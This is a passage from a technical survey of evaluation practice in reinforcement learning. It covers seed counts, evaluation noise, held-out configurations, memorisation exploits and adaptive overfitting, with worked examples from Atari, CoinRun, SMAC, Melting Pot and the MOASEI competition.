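Later work has adopted the recommended tools. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) averages the variants of each game, so that games with many variants don't count for more, and then reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases each run's score on the last tenth of training and bootstraps the difference between methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the field, warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and advises running several.

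Better tools haven't always brought more runs, as the single training seed per method in the TANDEM tests shows.

### Thirty training seeds and 64 maps

Reveron-Fonseca used the red-ball grid world to measure how many seeds a comparison needs. The grid is seven cells by seven and also contains a green key. The agent sees only the area in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up the ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two networks, one with a memory that carried information from step to step and one without, using the same 30 seeds for both. Each of the 60 resulting policies was tested on 64 maps that it hadn't seen in training.

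The network with memory succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the other in 58.9%. The first was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. Reveron-Fonseca then tested every policy three more times with new evaluation seeds. The averages hardly changed, but the scores of individual policies rose and fell. This evaluation noise accounted for 25% of the variance across training seeds in the gap between the two networks.

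Reveron-Fonseca used these variances to calculate how many training seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap when each policy is tested once. Both networks use the same seeds, so each seed requires two training runs.

| What is compared | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after training | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Average success over the learning curve | 2 | 3 | 9 |
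| Whether the network "acquired" the task | 24 | 93 | 369 |

The second row requires fewer seeds to detect a gap of 5 points, but 5 points on the learning-curve average is not equivalent to 5 points of final success. The same two networks differed by 25.1 points in final success and by only 5.8 points over the learning curve, because both scored poorly early in training. Detecting the actual difference between them would therefore take six or seven seeds with the learning-curve average and no more than three with the final success rate.

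The third row concerns a yes-or-no verdict. A network counted as having acquired the task if its success rate was at least 75% in two tests in a row during training. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated those tests with new evaluation seeds, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the verdict's variance. Near a threshold, a small change in score can reverse the verdict, so the same policy can pass with one set of seeds and fail with another. A competition that counts the episodes or scenarios an entry "solved" would have this problem whenever entries score near the threshold.

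Estimating the gap between the networks to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, and 178 if it covers new maps of the same kind. With 64 maps, variation between maps alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the permitted variance, which leaves little room for variation between training seeds. Based on those two seed counts, doubling the number of maps to 128 would reduce the requirement from 178 seeds to fewer than 40. With 56 maps or fewer, no number of seeds would be enough.

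### A real gap with the wrong explanation

These 60 runs don't establish that memory helps an agent find the ball, because the network with memory was also about four times larger and could count the steps of an episode. Counting is useful in this task because the reward for picking up the ball falls with every step and the episode ends after 32. More seeds would have made the benefit of memory look more certain without ruling out these other explanations.

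Reveron-Fonseca tested these explanations with new training seeds and 64 new maps. Some networks without memory received the current step number as an extra input. One of these was as large as the network with memory, and another was the original memory network with its memory erased at every step.

| Network | Success without the step number | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no memory | 61.9% | 90.7% |
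| Large, no memory | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |

The network with a working memory scored 95.0%, only 3.3 points more than the large network that had access to the time (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0). On the ten seeds that all the main networks shared, Reveron-Fonseca attributes 78% of the original gap to having access to the time, 9% to network size, and 13% to other effects of the memory.

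The experiment covers one task and small networks. Reveron-Fonseca also added several of the networks after seeing earlier results, and trained each of those on ten seeds. Still, each of the three networks did better with the step number on all ten seeds it could be compared on, by 24 to 29 points on average, which is hard to attribute to luck.

Claims about openness need the same kind of check. The smallest-fire rule provided one in the 2025 MOASEI competition, and running the two leading networks on thousands more seeds could not have served the same purpose.

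### Three runs that happened to agree

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each, in *CRAX*, a fast simulator for testing whether robots can learn while staying within safety limits. They then calculated how the 95% confidence interval narrows as seeds are added. Averaged over tasks, it was ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five.

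Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains from using more than five seeds as small, and use ten for their main results. Whether five are enough depends on the size of the difference between the methods being compared. If two methods each have an interval of ±22%, the interval for the difference between them is about ±31%. That is narrow enough to detect a method that is 50% better, but not one that is 10% better. Going from five seeds to 20 would at least halve the interval.

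On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more. A researcher who had stopped at three would have seen a small error bar and no sign that it was too small.

Such agreement is not unusual. If scores follow a bell curve, the spread estimated from three runs will be less than half the true spread about 22% of the time. With eight methods on eight tasks, this would happen in about 14 of the 64 combinations. Three runs can also miss occasional failures. If one training run in ten fails completely, all three will succeed 73% of the time. Even with 20 seeds, the intervals on the hardest tasks were still about 30%, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

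### Repeated runs of language-model agents

The results of language-model agents vary between runs even without retraining. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three coding models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects. They ran each model with two agent programs, and ran each pairing at two settings for the randomness of the model's word choices. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

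The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with identical settings. Setting randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change a word. Attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two attempts were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before the wording of the next step differed. One attempt then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

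The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With one run each, two equally good agents would then differ by 2 points or more in about 35% of comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain requires about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point gain requires 36. These runs repeat the test of a finished model, so they correspond to evaluation seeds. They don't measure how much a newly trained model would vary, or how much scores would vary on other software tasks. The figures will also differ for newer agents, because the scores of an agent that solves nearly every task can't vary as much.

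In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two agent setups on five tasks. With one run per task, one setup led by an average of 0.054. Its lead of 0.300 on a single task contributed 0.060 to that average, so it was slightly behind on the other four combined. When Jarmak then ran both setups three times on every task, the lead on that one task disappeared and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval that included zero.

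### More training seeds or more evaluation episodes

Testing a policy more reduces only the variation in that policy's scores, not the differences between trained policies. *Let's Play Again* (2019) had already separated these two sources of variation in Atari games. Because training a policy usually takes far more compute than testing it, researchers may be tempted to train only a few policies and test them thoroughly.

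Let $f$ be the share of evaluation noise in the variance between training seeds when each policy is tested once. If researchers test every policy $r$ times, the number of training seeds they need changes by a factor of

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{r}.$$

For the success rate in Reveron-Fonseca's audit, $f$ is 0.25, so testing each policy three times reduces the number of seeds needed for a 5-point gap from 43 to 36. Unlimited testing would reduce it only to about 32. For the yes-or-no verdict, $f$ is 0.76, and three tests per policy halve the number of seeds needed for a 10-point gap, from 93 to 46.

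The better choice also depends on how long training and testing take. In the audit, training one pair of networks took about 11 minutes on a laptop, and repeating all the tests of both networks three times took about 2 minutes. Judging the verdict would take about 17 hours of training with 93 pairs and no repeated tests, or about 10 hours in total with 46 pairs and three repeats. For the success rate, repeated testing saves fewer training seeds, but it is still worthwhile because researchers need to repeat only the final test.

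Researchers can estimate $f$ in a pilot by training a few policies, testing each one twice with different evaluation seeds, and comparing the two sets of scores. If the policies that did well in the first test also did well in the second, most of the variation comes from training, so adding training seeds helps more than adding evaluation. In the audit, the correlation between the two tests was 0.81 for the network with memory and 0.70 for the one without.

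A competition such as MOASEI ranks finished policies, so its organisers cannot add training seeds. They can add only evaluation episodes or configurations.

### When more seeds are too expensive

Many researchers reasonably object that all these runs take too much computing time and money. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Jarmak points out that three runs of a language-model agent cost about three times as much as one.

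Agarwal and colleagues accept the objection and propose that researchers keep to three to ten runs but report an interval instead of a single number. Their stratified bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each game and recalculates the overall score. This works fairly well on Atari 100k because three runs on 26 games give 78 scores, and luck on one game partly cancels luck on another. Even so, the intervals were too narrow with three runs. A benchmark with three configurations and three runs of each would have only nine scores to resample. The method also treats the games as a fixed set, so the interval doesn't apply to new games.

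An interval shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. If the interval for the difference between two methods runs from −5 to 12 points, the study hasn't established which is better. That is acceptable in a research paper, but competition organizers would have to declare a tie or do more runs.

Faster simulators weaken the objection. Tomilin and colleagues completed all their experiments in two weeks on one graphics processor and estimate that an older simulator would have needed almost a year. Reveron-Fonseca's 60 runs took about six and a half hours on a laptop. MOASEI's worlds are also small, with a handful of agents, so many entrants may be able to repeat training. Faster simulators and small worlds help little in experiments with large language models, where the model itself accounts for most of the cost.

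Another way to save runs is sequential stopping, adding seeds one at a time and stopping as soon as the result is clear. Repeating an ordinary significance test along the way produces too many false positives. Suppose a researcher tests two equally good methods after five seeds and, if the result isn't significant, adds five more and tests again. The chance of a false positive at the 0.05 level rises to about 8%, and with five looks it reaches about 14%. A simple remedy is Pocock's method, in which the researcher fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each one, about 0.029 for two looks and 0.016 for five.

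A test based on betting lets the researcher check the results after every seed. The researcher starts with 1 point and, before each new training seed, bets half of their points that method A will beat method B. A win increases the points by half, and a loss halves them. If the methods are equally likely to win, the expected number of points stays at 1, however long the betting goes on. The chance of ever reaching 20 points is then at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop once they reach 20 points and claim that A wins more often than B, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

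Eight wins in a row are enough to stop the test, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. In Reveron-Fonseca's first comparison, where the network with memory never lost, the test would have stopped after eight pairs of training runs, or nine if the tie came early. That would have taken 16 or 18 runs instead of 60, though the larger number was needed to estimate the separate sources of variation. However, an experiment that stops as soon as the lead looks convincing tends to overstate the lead.

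The savings are large only when one method is clearly better. If A beats B on 60% of training seeds, the best stake is a fifth of the points, and reaching 20 takes about 150 pairs on average. A sign test with a fixed sample needs about as many pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sequential stopping would therefore have saved little in the close contest between the University of Tehran and Markov Mayhem.

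## Experiments on policies tested outside their training configurations

Extra seeds make a score on familiar configurations more precise, but they don't show how a policy will perform on new ones. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) describes a related problem, environment overfitting, in which a learning method does well in the environment where researchers test it and badly in others it was meant for. Its extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a program learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The best policy is well known, so a "learning" method that contains it from the start will beat every method that actually learns. Researchers can also overfit unintentionally by adjusting a method until it suits the one environment they use.

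Whiteson and colleagues proposed scoring methods on random draws from a generalised environment,

$$G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle,$$

where $\Theta$ is a set of environments and $\mu$ gives the probability of drawing each one. In one such task, a program has to hold a helicopter in place, and the wind differs from trial to trial. A designer can practise for as long as they like but can't know the wind in the next trial.

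One study compared versions of tile coding, a learning technique that divides the range of each measurement into intervals. Ordinary tile coding needs to know the range in advance, while an adaptive version widens it when larger values appear. The researchers made random variants of three standard tasks, used 25 variants to choose the best of 3,024 settings for each version, and tested that setting on 100 new variants. The adaptive version clearly beat one that used a single wide range for all variants, and roughly matched one that received the exact range for each variant. Adaptiveness would have shown no benefit on a single fixed task, because a designer can find the range by trial and error.

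Organisers can publish $G$, the distribution from which environments are drawn, or keep it secret. Publishing it lets researchers compare methods developed years apart, but if $G$ only approximates the real conditions, entrants may specialise in the approximation. If $G$ is secret, entrants get a fixed set of practice environments and a neutral party tests their methods on other draws from it. Whiteson and colleagues recommend secrecy for one-off competitions, because $G$ is hard to keep secret for years. MOASEI's 2025 plan was similar to the secret approach, in that entrants would train on shared scenarios and be tested on two or three new ones whose settings and seeds would stay hidden until the end.

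### Memorised mazes and the number of training levels

A policy can overfit when training reuses the same few levels, even if the simulator could supply unlimited fresh data. Whiteson and colleagues thought this unlimited supply made a trained policy unlikely to overfit its training data. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained networks to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in grid mazes, where the highest possible score was always 2.1. In a second version, they flipped the value of each object in the training mazes with probability one half. The flips were fixed for each maze, so a network could score well only by memorising individual mazes.

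| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training mazes | Normal rewards: new mazes | Flipped rewards: training mazes | Flipped rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training scores were perfect in every row, so they could not be used to predict that the networks trained on ten mazes would fail on new ones. With flipped rewards, there was no pattern to learn, but networks could still play almost perfectly on 1,000 mazes by memorising them. The scores are averages over the three best networks in each group.

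*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often below random play on new levels. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training levels are enough for an agent to generalize, using CoinRun, a platform game that builds each level from a seed. They trained a small network and a deeper one on different numbers of levels, repeating each experiment with five training seeds. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

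| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 500 levels, the two networks differed by about one point on those levels and by ten on new ones. A benchmark that used only the training levels would not have shown most of the difference.

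The number of training levels needed to close the gap between training and new levels varies a lot between games. In a maze game from the same study, the deeper network (with a memory added) solved only 83% of new mazes after training on 8,000, against 98% of its training mazes, and the gap nearly closed at 64,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on Procgen, a collection of 16 games, and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid, whose simple grid worlds vary less.

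In MOASEI, the closest equivalent to a CoinRun level is a starting map or a file of passengers. The 2025 competition supplied only three starting situations for wildfire and 60 passenger files for ride-sharing, but entrants could write more configuration files themselves. CoinRun's networks also had to learn from raw images, which probably takes more variety than learning from a short list of fires and firefighters. The CoinRun figures are a reason to train on many generated configurations, but they don't show how many a wildfire policy needs.

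### Reading a generalisation gap

For a policy $\pi$, the generalisation gap is

$$g(\pi) = \hat{\mu}_{\text{train}}(\pi) - \hat{\mu}_{\text{held-out}}(\pi).$$

A policy can have a small gap and still play badly. In some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that the gap was small only because the policies were bad at both the training levels and the new ones. The gap can also shrink because training scores fall. When the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the small CoinRun network's gap dropped by 31 points, of which 21 came from better play on new levels and 10 from worse play on the training levels. A competition should therefore rank entries by their held-out scores and use the gap to help explain them.

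In CoinRun, the training and test levels come from the same generator, so on average they are equally hard. Hand-written configurations may differ in difficulty. Suppose a trained firefighting policy averages 40 on the public configurations and 25 on the held-out ones, while the rule "fight the smallest fire" averages 30 and 22. The rule is not trained, so it cannot overfit, and its 8-point drop probably means that the held-out configurations are harder. That leaves about 7 points of the trained policy's 15-point drop to explain. This correction is rough, since harder configurations may not lower every policy's score by the same amount, but it requires only a baseline that the organisers already run. Reveron-Fonseca could make a similar check in the red-ball grid world, where random play succeeded on 15.6% of the maps used during development and 14.1% of the test maps.

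### Winning without looking

The mazes show networks memorising places. If every episode is identical, a program can do something cruder and memorise a list of actions.

The Atari console had no source of randomness, so the same actions in a game always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It records the action sequences it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

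Their countermeasure, sticky actions, makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the program chooses $a_t$ at step $t$, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. A memorised sequence that changes action 20 times then has a $0.75^{20}$ chance of running without a delay, or about 1 in 300. A policy that watches the screen can usually correct for a late action. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a well-known learning method:

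| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Random starting positions are a weaker defence. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after the start, so a program like the Brute can learn a sequence of actions for each position.

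The same weakness appeared in team games. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which every battle on a map began with the same units in the same places. They trained policies that received only the time step and the number of the unit they controlled, with no information about allies or enemies. On several maps, these policies won as often as policies with normal observations. The restricted approach failed to produce a good policy on only four of the 14 maps.

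SMACv2, their replacement, draws new unit types and starting positions for every battle. The blind policies failed on all of its maps, including those where ordinary methods won often. Organisers of other benchmarks could copy this test with little effort by training a blind policy as an extra baseline. If it scores well, the benchmark doesn't require agents to react to what happens, even though a benchmark for open systems is mostly supposed to measure how agents react to arrivals and departures.

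Published evaluation seeds would make an open-system benchmark vulnerable in the same way. If entrants know that the organisers will use seed 7, they can replay it until they learn that lightning strikes cell 5 at step 12, and send a firefighter there beforehand. free-range-zoo makes this easier than most simulators do because its random draws stay aligned whatever the agents do. This is good for paired comparisons, but it also means that lightning still strikes the memorised cell at the memorised step after the policy changes its other moves. In ride-sharing, a program could recognise a published file from its first passengers and follow routes its designer worked out months earlier, without using any of the limited time for each decision.

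Hidden seeds prevent these tricks because entrants can't prepare for a particular run. Sticky actions prevent them less reliably. When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions, random starts, or both to the training mazes, networks that failed on new mazes still scored well on the training ones. A network that has memorised a maze can still navigate it after one wrong step. Sticky actions would also change the task in MOASEI's ride-sharing track, where actions always succeed. They make sense for a deterministic game with no other source of variety, but new seeds and new maps are a better test where a simulator can produce them.

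### New seeds, new settings and wider ranges

Hidden seeds leave the configuration as it was. In the 2025 wildfire track, the fires started in the same cells under every seed, so a policy could pass a hidden-seed test by learning those particular maps very well. The word "unseen" covers tests of very different difficulty. Suppose an entrant trained at ignition rates of 0.2 and 0.6 per step:

| Test | Ignition rate | What a good score shows |
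|---|---|---|
| New seeds, known configuration | 0.2 or 0.6 | The policy copes with new chance events |
| New configuration within the training range | 0.4 | It can fill in between settings it has met |
| Configuration beyond the training range | 0.9 | It still works when conditions get more extreme |

Cobbe and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark by Packer and colleagues that separated the last two by training and testing on different ranges of a simulator's parameters. Cobbe and colleagues' own CoinRun levels, SMACv2's battles and the hundred worlds of the TANDEM tests belong in the top row, because the generator and its probabilities are the same in training and testing. This row covers a wide range of tests, since a generator can vary a great deal. The NetHack Challenge of 2021 also kept to known rules and settings, but entrants could not have memorised the dungeons because the game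 builds a new one every time.

"Within the range" is ambiguous when several settings vary. MOASEI's WS1 starts with all the firefighters, two fires and slow ignition, and WS3 with no firefighters, four fires and fast ignition. A configuration with no firefighters, two fires and slow ignition combines values from both in a new way. A policy might have learned to associate starting without firefighters with fast ignition. Organisers should therefore say whether they held out single values or combinations.

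Two different seeds can also produce the same map, especially on a small grid. Reveron-Fonseca therefore compared the walls, objects and starting positions of every map and removed duplicates, both within and between sets of maps. Without that step, some maps counted as new may be repeats of earlier ones with a different seed.

### Contests that hid the other players

The 2023 Melting Pot contest focused on another kind of novelty, unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot is a collection of grid-world games for groups whose interests partly conflict. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents may know the game, and that the test is to mix them with players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the original version, which had about 85 test scenarios. It used reinforcement learning to create the unfamiliar players, which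 saved a lot of manual work.

According to AIcrowd, the site that ran the contest, the organisers named four games in advance, with up to sixteen agents playing at once, and scored entries on held-out scenarios. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues write in *Melting Pot Contest* that it was meant to test how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. The score was the average return of the entrant's own agents, rescaled for each game. On this scale, 0 matches the worst baseline and 1 the best, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a reanalysis of the entries with public code and data.

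The 2024 Concordia Contest ran a similar test of language-model agents, which talk and act through text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five types of situation, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends, and a labour dispute. Entrants practised on public scenarios and received feedback. The organisers then ranked the submissions on held-out scenarios using Elo ratings, a chess system based on pairwise results. The top five played one another to decide the winner.

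Each scenario ran in either "resident" mode, where copies of the entry made up most of the group alongside a few unfamiliar agents, or "visitor" mode, where a single copy joined a group of unfamiliar agents. An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may do badly as a visitor, because it has to work out the conventions the others follow.

Entrants submitted only the program around the language model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. This made the comparison fairer, but each score reflects a program and a model together. Some agents had moderate success at negotiating but struggled where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues tested agents from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones. The scenarios were also unseen in a weaker sense than the test levels in CoinRun, because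 the organisers hid them from the entrants, but any large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about haggling.

MOASEI doesn't yet test how policies perform alongside unfamiliar teammates. In its wildfire track, every firefighter follows the entrant's policy, including those who return from refilling, whereas real crews take in people who trained elsewhere. Organisers could add this test with little extra work by having one firefighter follow the entrant's policy and the rest follow the smallest-fire rule, then having one follow the rule and the rest follow the entrant's policy.

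Other contests at AAMAS 2026 also tested adaptation. AAMAS's *Competitions* page lists a challenge in which the environment shifts, and Planet Wars, a strategy game that entrants had to play under a wide range of settings and against varied opponents.

### Holding out openness in levels

MOASEI's 2025 ride-sharing configurations nearly form a scale of task openness. DR1 has 11 passengers at the start and 1 later, DR2 has 6 and 6, and DR3 has 1 and 11. The total is always 12, so the configurations differ in how much of the work a planner can see in advance. Holding out configurations with 9 and 3 or 3 and 9 would test policies within that range. A configuration with 1 passenger at the start and 20 later would test them outside it, but it would also add passengers, so a drop in the share of passengers served might come from the heavier workload.

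The wildfire configurations are less tidy, and raw scores are hard to compare across them because even the best policies score below zero on WS3. Rescaling the published 2025 scores as in the Melting Pot contest, with the idle policy at 0 and the smallest-fire rule at 1, gives a clearer picture:

| Policy | WS1 | WS2 | WS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tehran | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Markov Mayhem | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
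| BIT Student | 0.81 | 0.77 | crash |
| Largest fire (baseline) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The largest-fire rule does nearly as well as the smallest-fire rule when new fires are rare, but falls behind when they are common. WS1 and WS2 differ only in ignition rate, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.70 very probably comes from the faster ignition. The further drop to 0.57 can't be traced to any one setting, because several changed at once. The two trained networks perform about as well as the smallest-fire rule throughout.

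A panel designed for this purpose would vary each setting separately. The values below are only an illustration:

| Setting | Training | Held out, within range | Held out, beyond range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fires per step (task openness) | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Steps needed to refill (agent openness) | 2, 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of equipment wear per step (frame openness) | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
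| Firefighters on the team | 3, 5 | 4 | 7 |

Team size belongs in the panel because a network built for five firefighters may be unable to run with seven, even though a team of seven that never changes is a closed system. If the network crashed, the organisers would learn only that it had crashed. Publishing the largest team size and the largest number of fires in advance avoids such crashes without revealing the exact test values.

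Changing one setting at a time from a single training configuration requires eight held-out configurations, one for each value in the last two columns. Testing all combinations of the four values in each row would require 256. Changing one setting at a time shows which kind of openness causes trouble but misses problems that appear only when settings change together. For example, a team may cope with frequent fires or slow refills alone but fail when it faces both. Adding a few configurations that combine the most plausible pairs of extreme values would catch the worst of these problems. Each level of a setting also needs several maps, since a single map could be unusually easy or hard.

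Whiteson and colleagues discussed a problem with averaging over such a panel. A configuration with more fires offers more points, so it can dominate a plain average. Rescaling scores against baselines helps, as long as the best baseline clearly beats the worst at every level. One can also estimate the probability that policy A outscores policy B on a randomly drawn configuration from the panel. When Whiteson and colleagues tested a mixture of three tasks, the adaptive agent with the highest average did significantly worse by this measure than the agent chosen for its head-to-head wins. A fire service that cares about total damage should still prefer the average.

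### The charge that the held-out set is arbitrary

The choice of held-out configurations can change a benchmark's result, so an entrant who loses can fairly question it. Gorsane and colleagues made QMIX's lead over VDN disappear by picking six of 14 maps, and Whiteson and colleagues say they designed their distribution to favour the adaptive method. According to Cobbe and colleagues' summary of the Zelda study and its companion games, success on levels made by people also depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels.

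Dropping the held-out set, however, would leave the benchmark just as arbitrary, because somebody chose the public configurations too. Scoring only on those would also reward memorisation.

Part of the objection also confuses fitting with overfitting, which Whiteson and colleagues distinguish. Fitting means specialising in the conditions a method is meant for, at the expense of others, and is desirable. For example, a policy for a dry region should handle frequent ignitions well but needn't handle swamps. Overfitting means specialising in the test at the expense of the conditions the method is meant for. A held-out set is open to criticism when its organisers never say which conditions they care about, because nobody can then tell fitting from overfitting.

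Organisers should publish the ranges and probabilities before the deadline and draw the configurations at random after it. Entrants can then dispute the ranges while there is still time to change them, and nobody can suspect the organisers of favouring an entry they have already seen. Choosing the ranges still requires judgement. Whiteson and colleagues suggest drawing even the distribution at random from a set of plausible ones, but they concede that this could require too many trials to be practical.

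Testing on a second, independently drawn set of configurations shows how much the results depend on the particular configurations used. Reveron-Fonseca ran the main comparisons on two sets of 64 maps from the same generator, one used during development and one sealed until the analysis was final. The network with memory led the large network that received the step number by 4.9 points on the first set and 3.3 on the second. Erasing the memory lowered the score by 32.1 points on the first set and 28.0 on the second. The two measurements also used different saved versions of the networks, so their agreement is reassuring about the effect of the saved version as well as the maps. It is not evidence about maps from another generator, so Ellis and colleagues advise researchers to test on several benchmarks where they can.

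Publishing the scores for each level lets readers apply their own weights. An entry that leads at every level stays ahead under any weighting. If two entries swap places as fires become more frequent, the swap is more informative than either average. The organisers can still name a winner using weights they announced beforehand.

Configurations beyond the training range are the hardest to justify including in a ranking, because they have no natural limit. Any firefighting policy fails if fires spread fast enough, so the organisers' choice of how far to go could decide the winner. It would be better to report those scores separately, as a curve. For a trained policy, the most useful point on the curve is the ignition rate above which it scores lower than the smallest-fire rule, which is one line of code and needs no training.

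## Reused test sets and public archives of submissions

Once organisers publish scores on a held-out configuration, entrants can use those scores to choose between policies, which makes later scores on the same configuration harder to trust. Even in the first round, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because it is partly due to luck.

### The best of ten equal entries

The top score's expected excess over the true average grows slowly with the number of equally good entries. The table assumes independent errors that follow a bell curve, with a standard error of 0.27 completed trips, as estimated for DLC on new configurations:

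| Equally good entries | Expected excess of the top score, in standard errors | In trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.88 |

In a real competition, the errors are partly shared because every entry runs on the same configurations, and an easy set raises all the scores. If half of the error variance is shared, the expected excess for ten entries falls from 0.42 to about 0.29 trips. The excess is also smaller when one policy is clearly better than the rest, since that policy would win without luck.

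Organisers can remove this bias by rerunning the winner on new configurations and publishing the second score. The rerun requires only enough episodes to evaluate one policy.

### Learning from the scores

The problem is worse when entrants can submit repeatedly. Suppose a team sends 50 versions of a firefighting policy to a live leaderboard with fixed hidden seeds and keeps every change that raises its score. Some of those changes help only on those seeds. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a team's gains that comes from choosing entries by their earlier scores on a test set and doesn't carry over to new tests. Hiding the seeds doesn't prevent it, because the scores contain information about the seeds.

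Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme case in which the entrant knows nothing about the task. The contest is to guess 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and the entrant submits sets of random guesses. About half of the sets score slightly above 50% by luck. The entrant keeps those and, for each label, submits the answer that most of them gave, which combines their small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the best single set would score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, but the vote would score 50% on new labels.

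Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without any intention to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label. The analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although no rule could do better than 50% on new records.

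MOASEI has avoided most of this risk because each team submits one finished policy per track and gets no score before the deadline. The risk would appear if the organisers added a live leaderboard or used the same hidden configurations for several years.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which lets an analyst use the holdout set only indirectly. For each proposed rule, it compares the average result on the training data with the average on the holdout data. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in their experiment, with some random noise), it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels,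 Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the measurements carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good rule.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout cases to answer 100 questions, with a budget of one, so that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. For a claim about new configurations, each configuration counts as one case, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a competition with six. Thresholdout also assumes that the training and holdout cases come from the same source. If the organisers wrote harder configurations for the test, Thresholdout would use up its budget on differences in difficulty.

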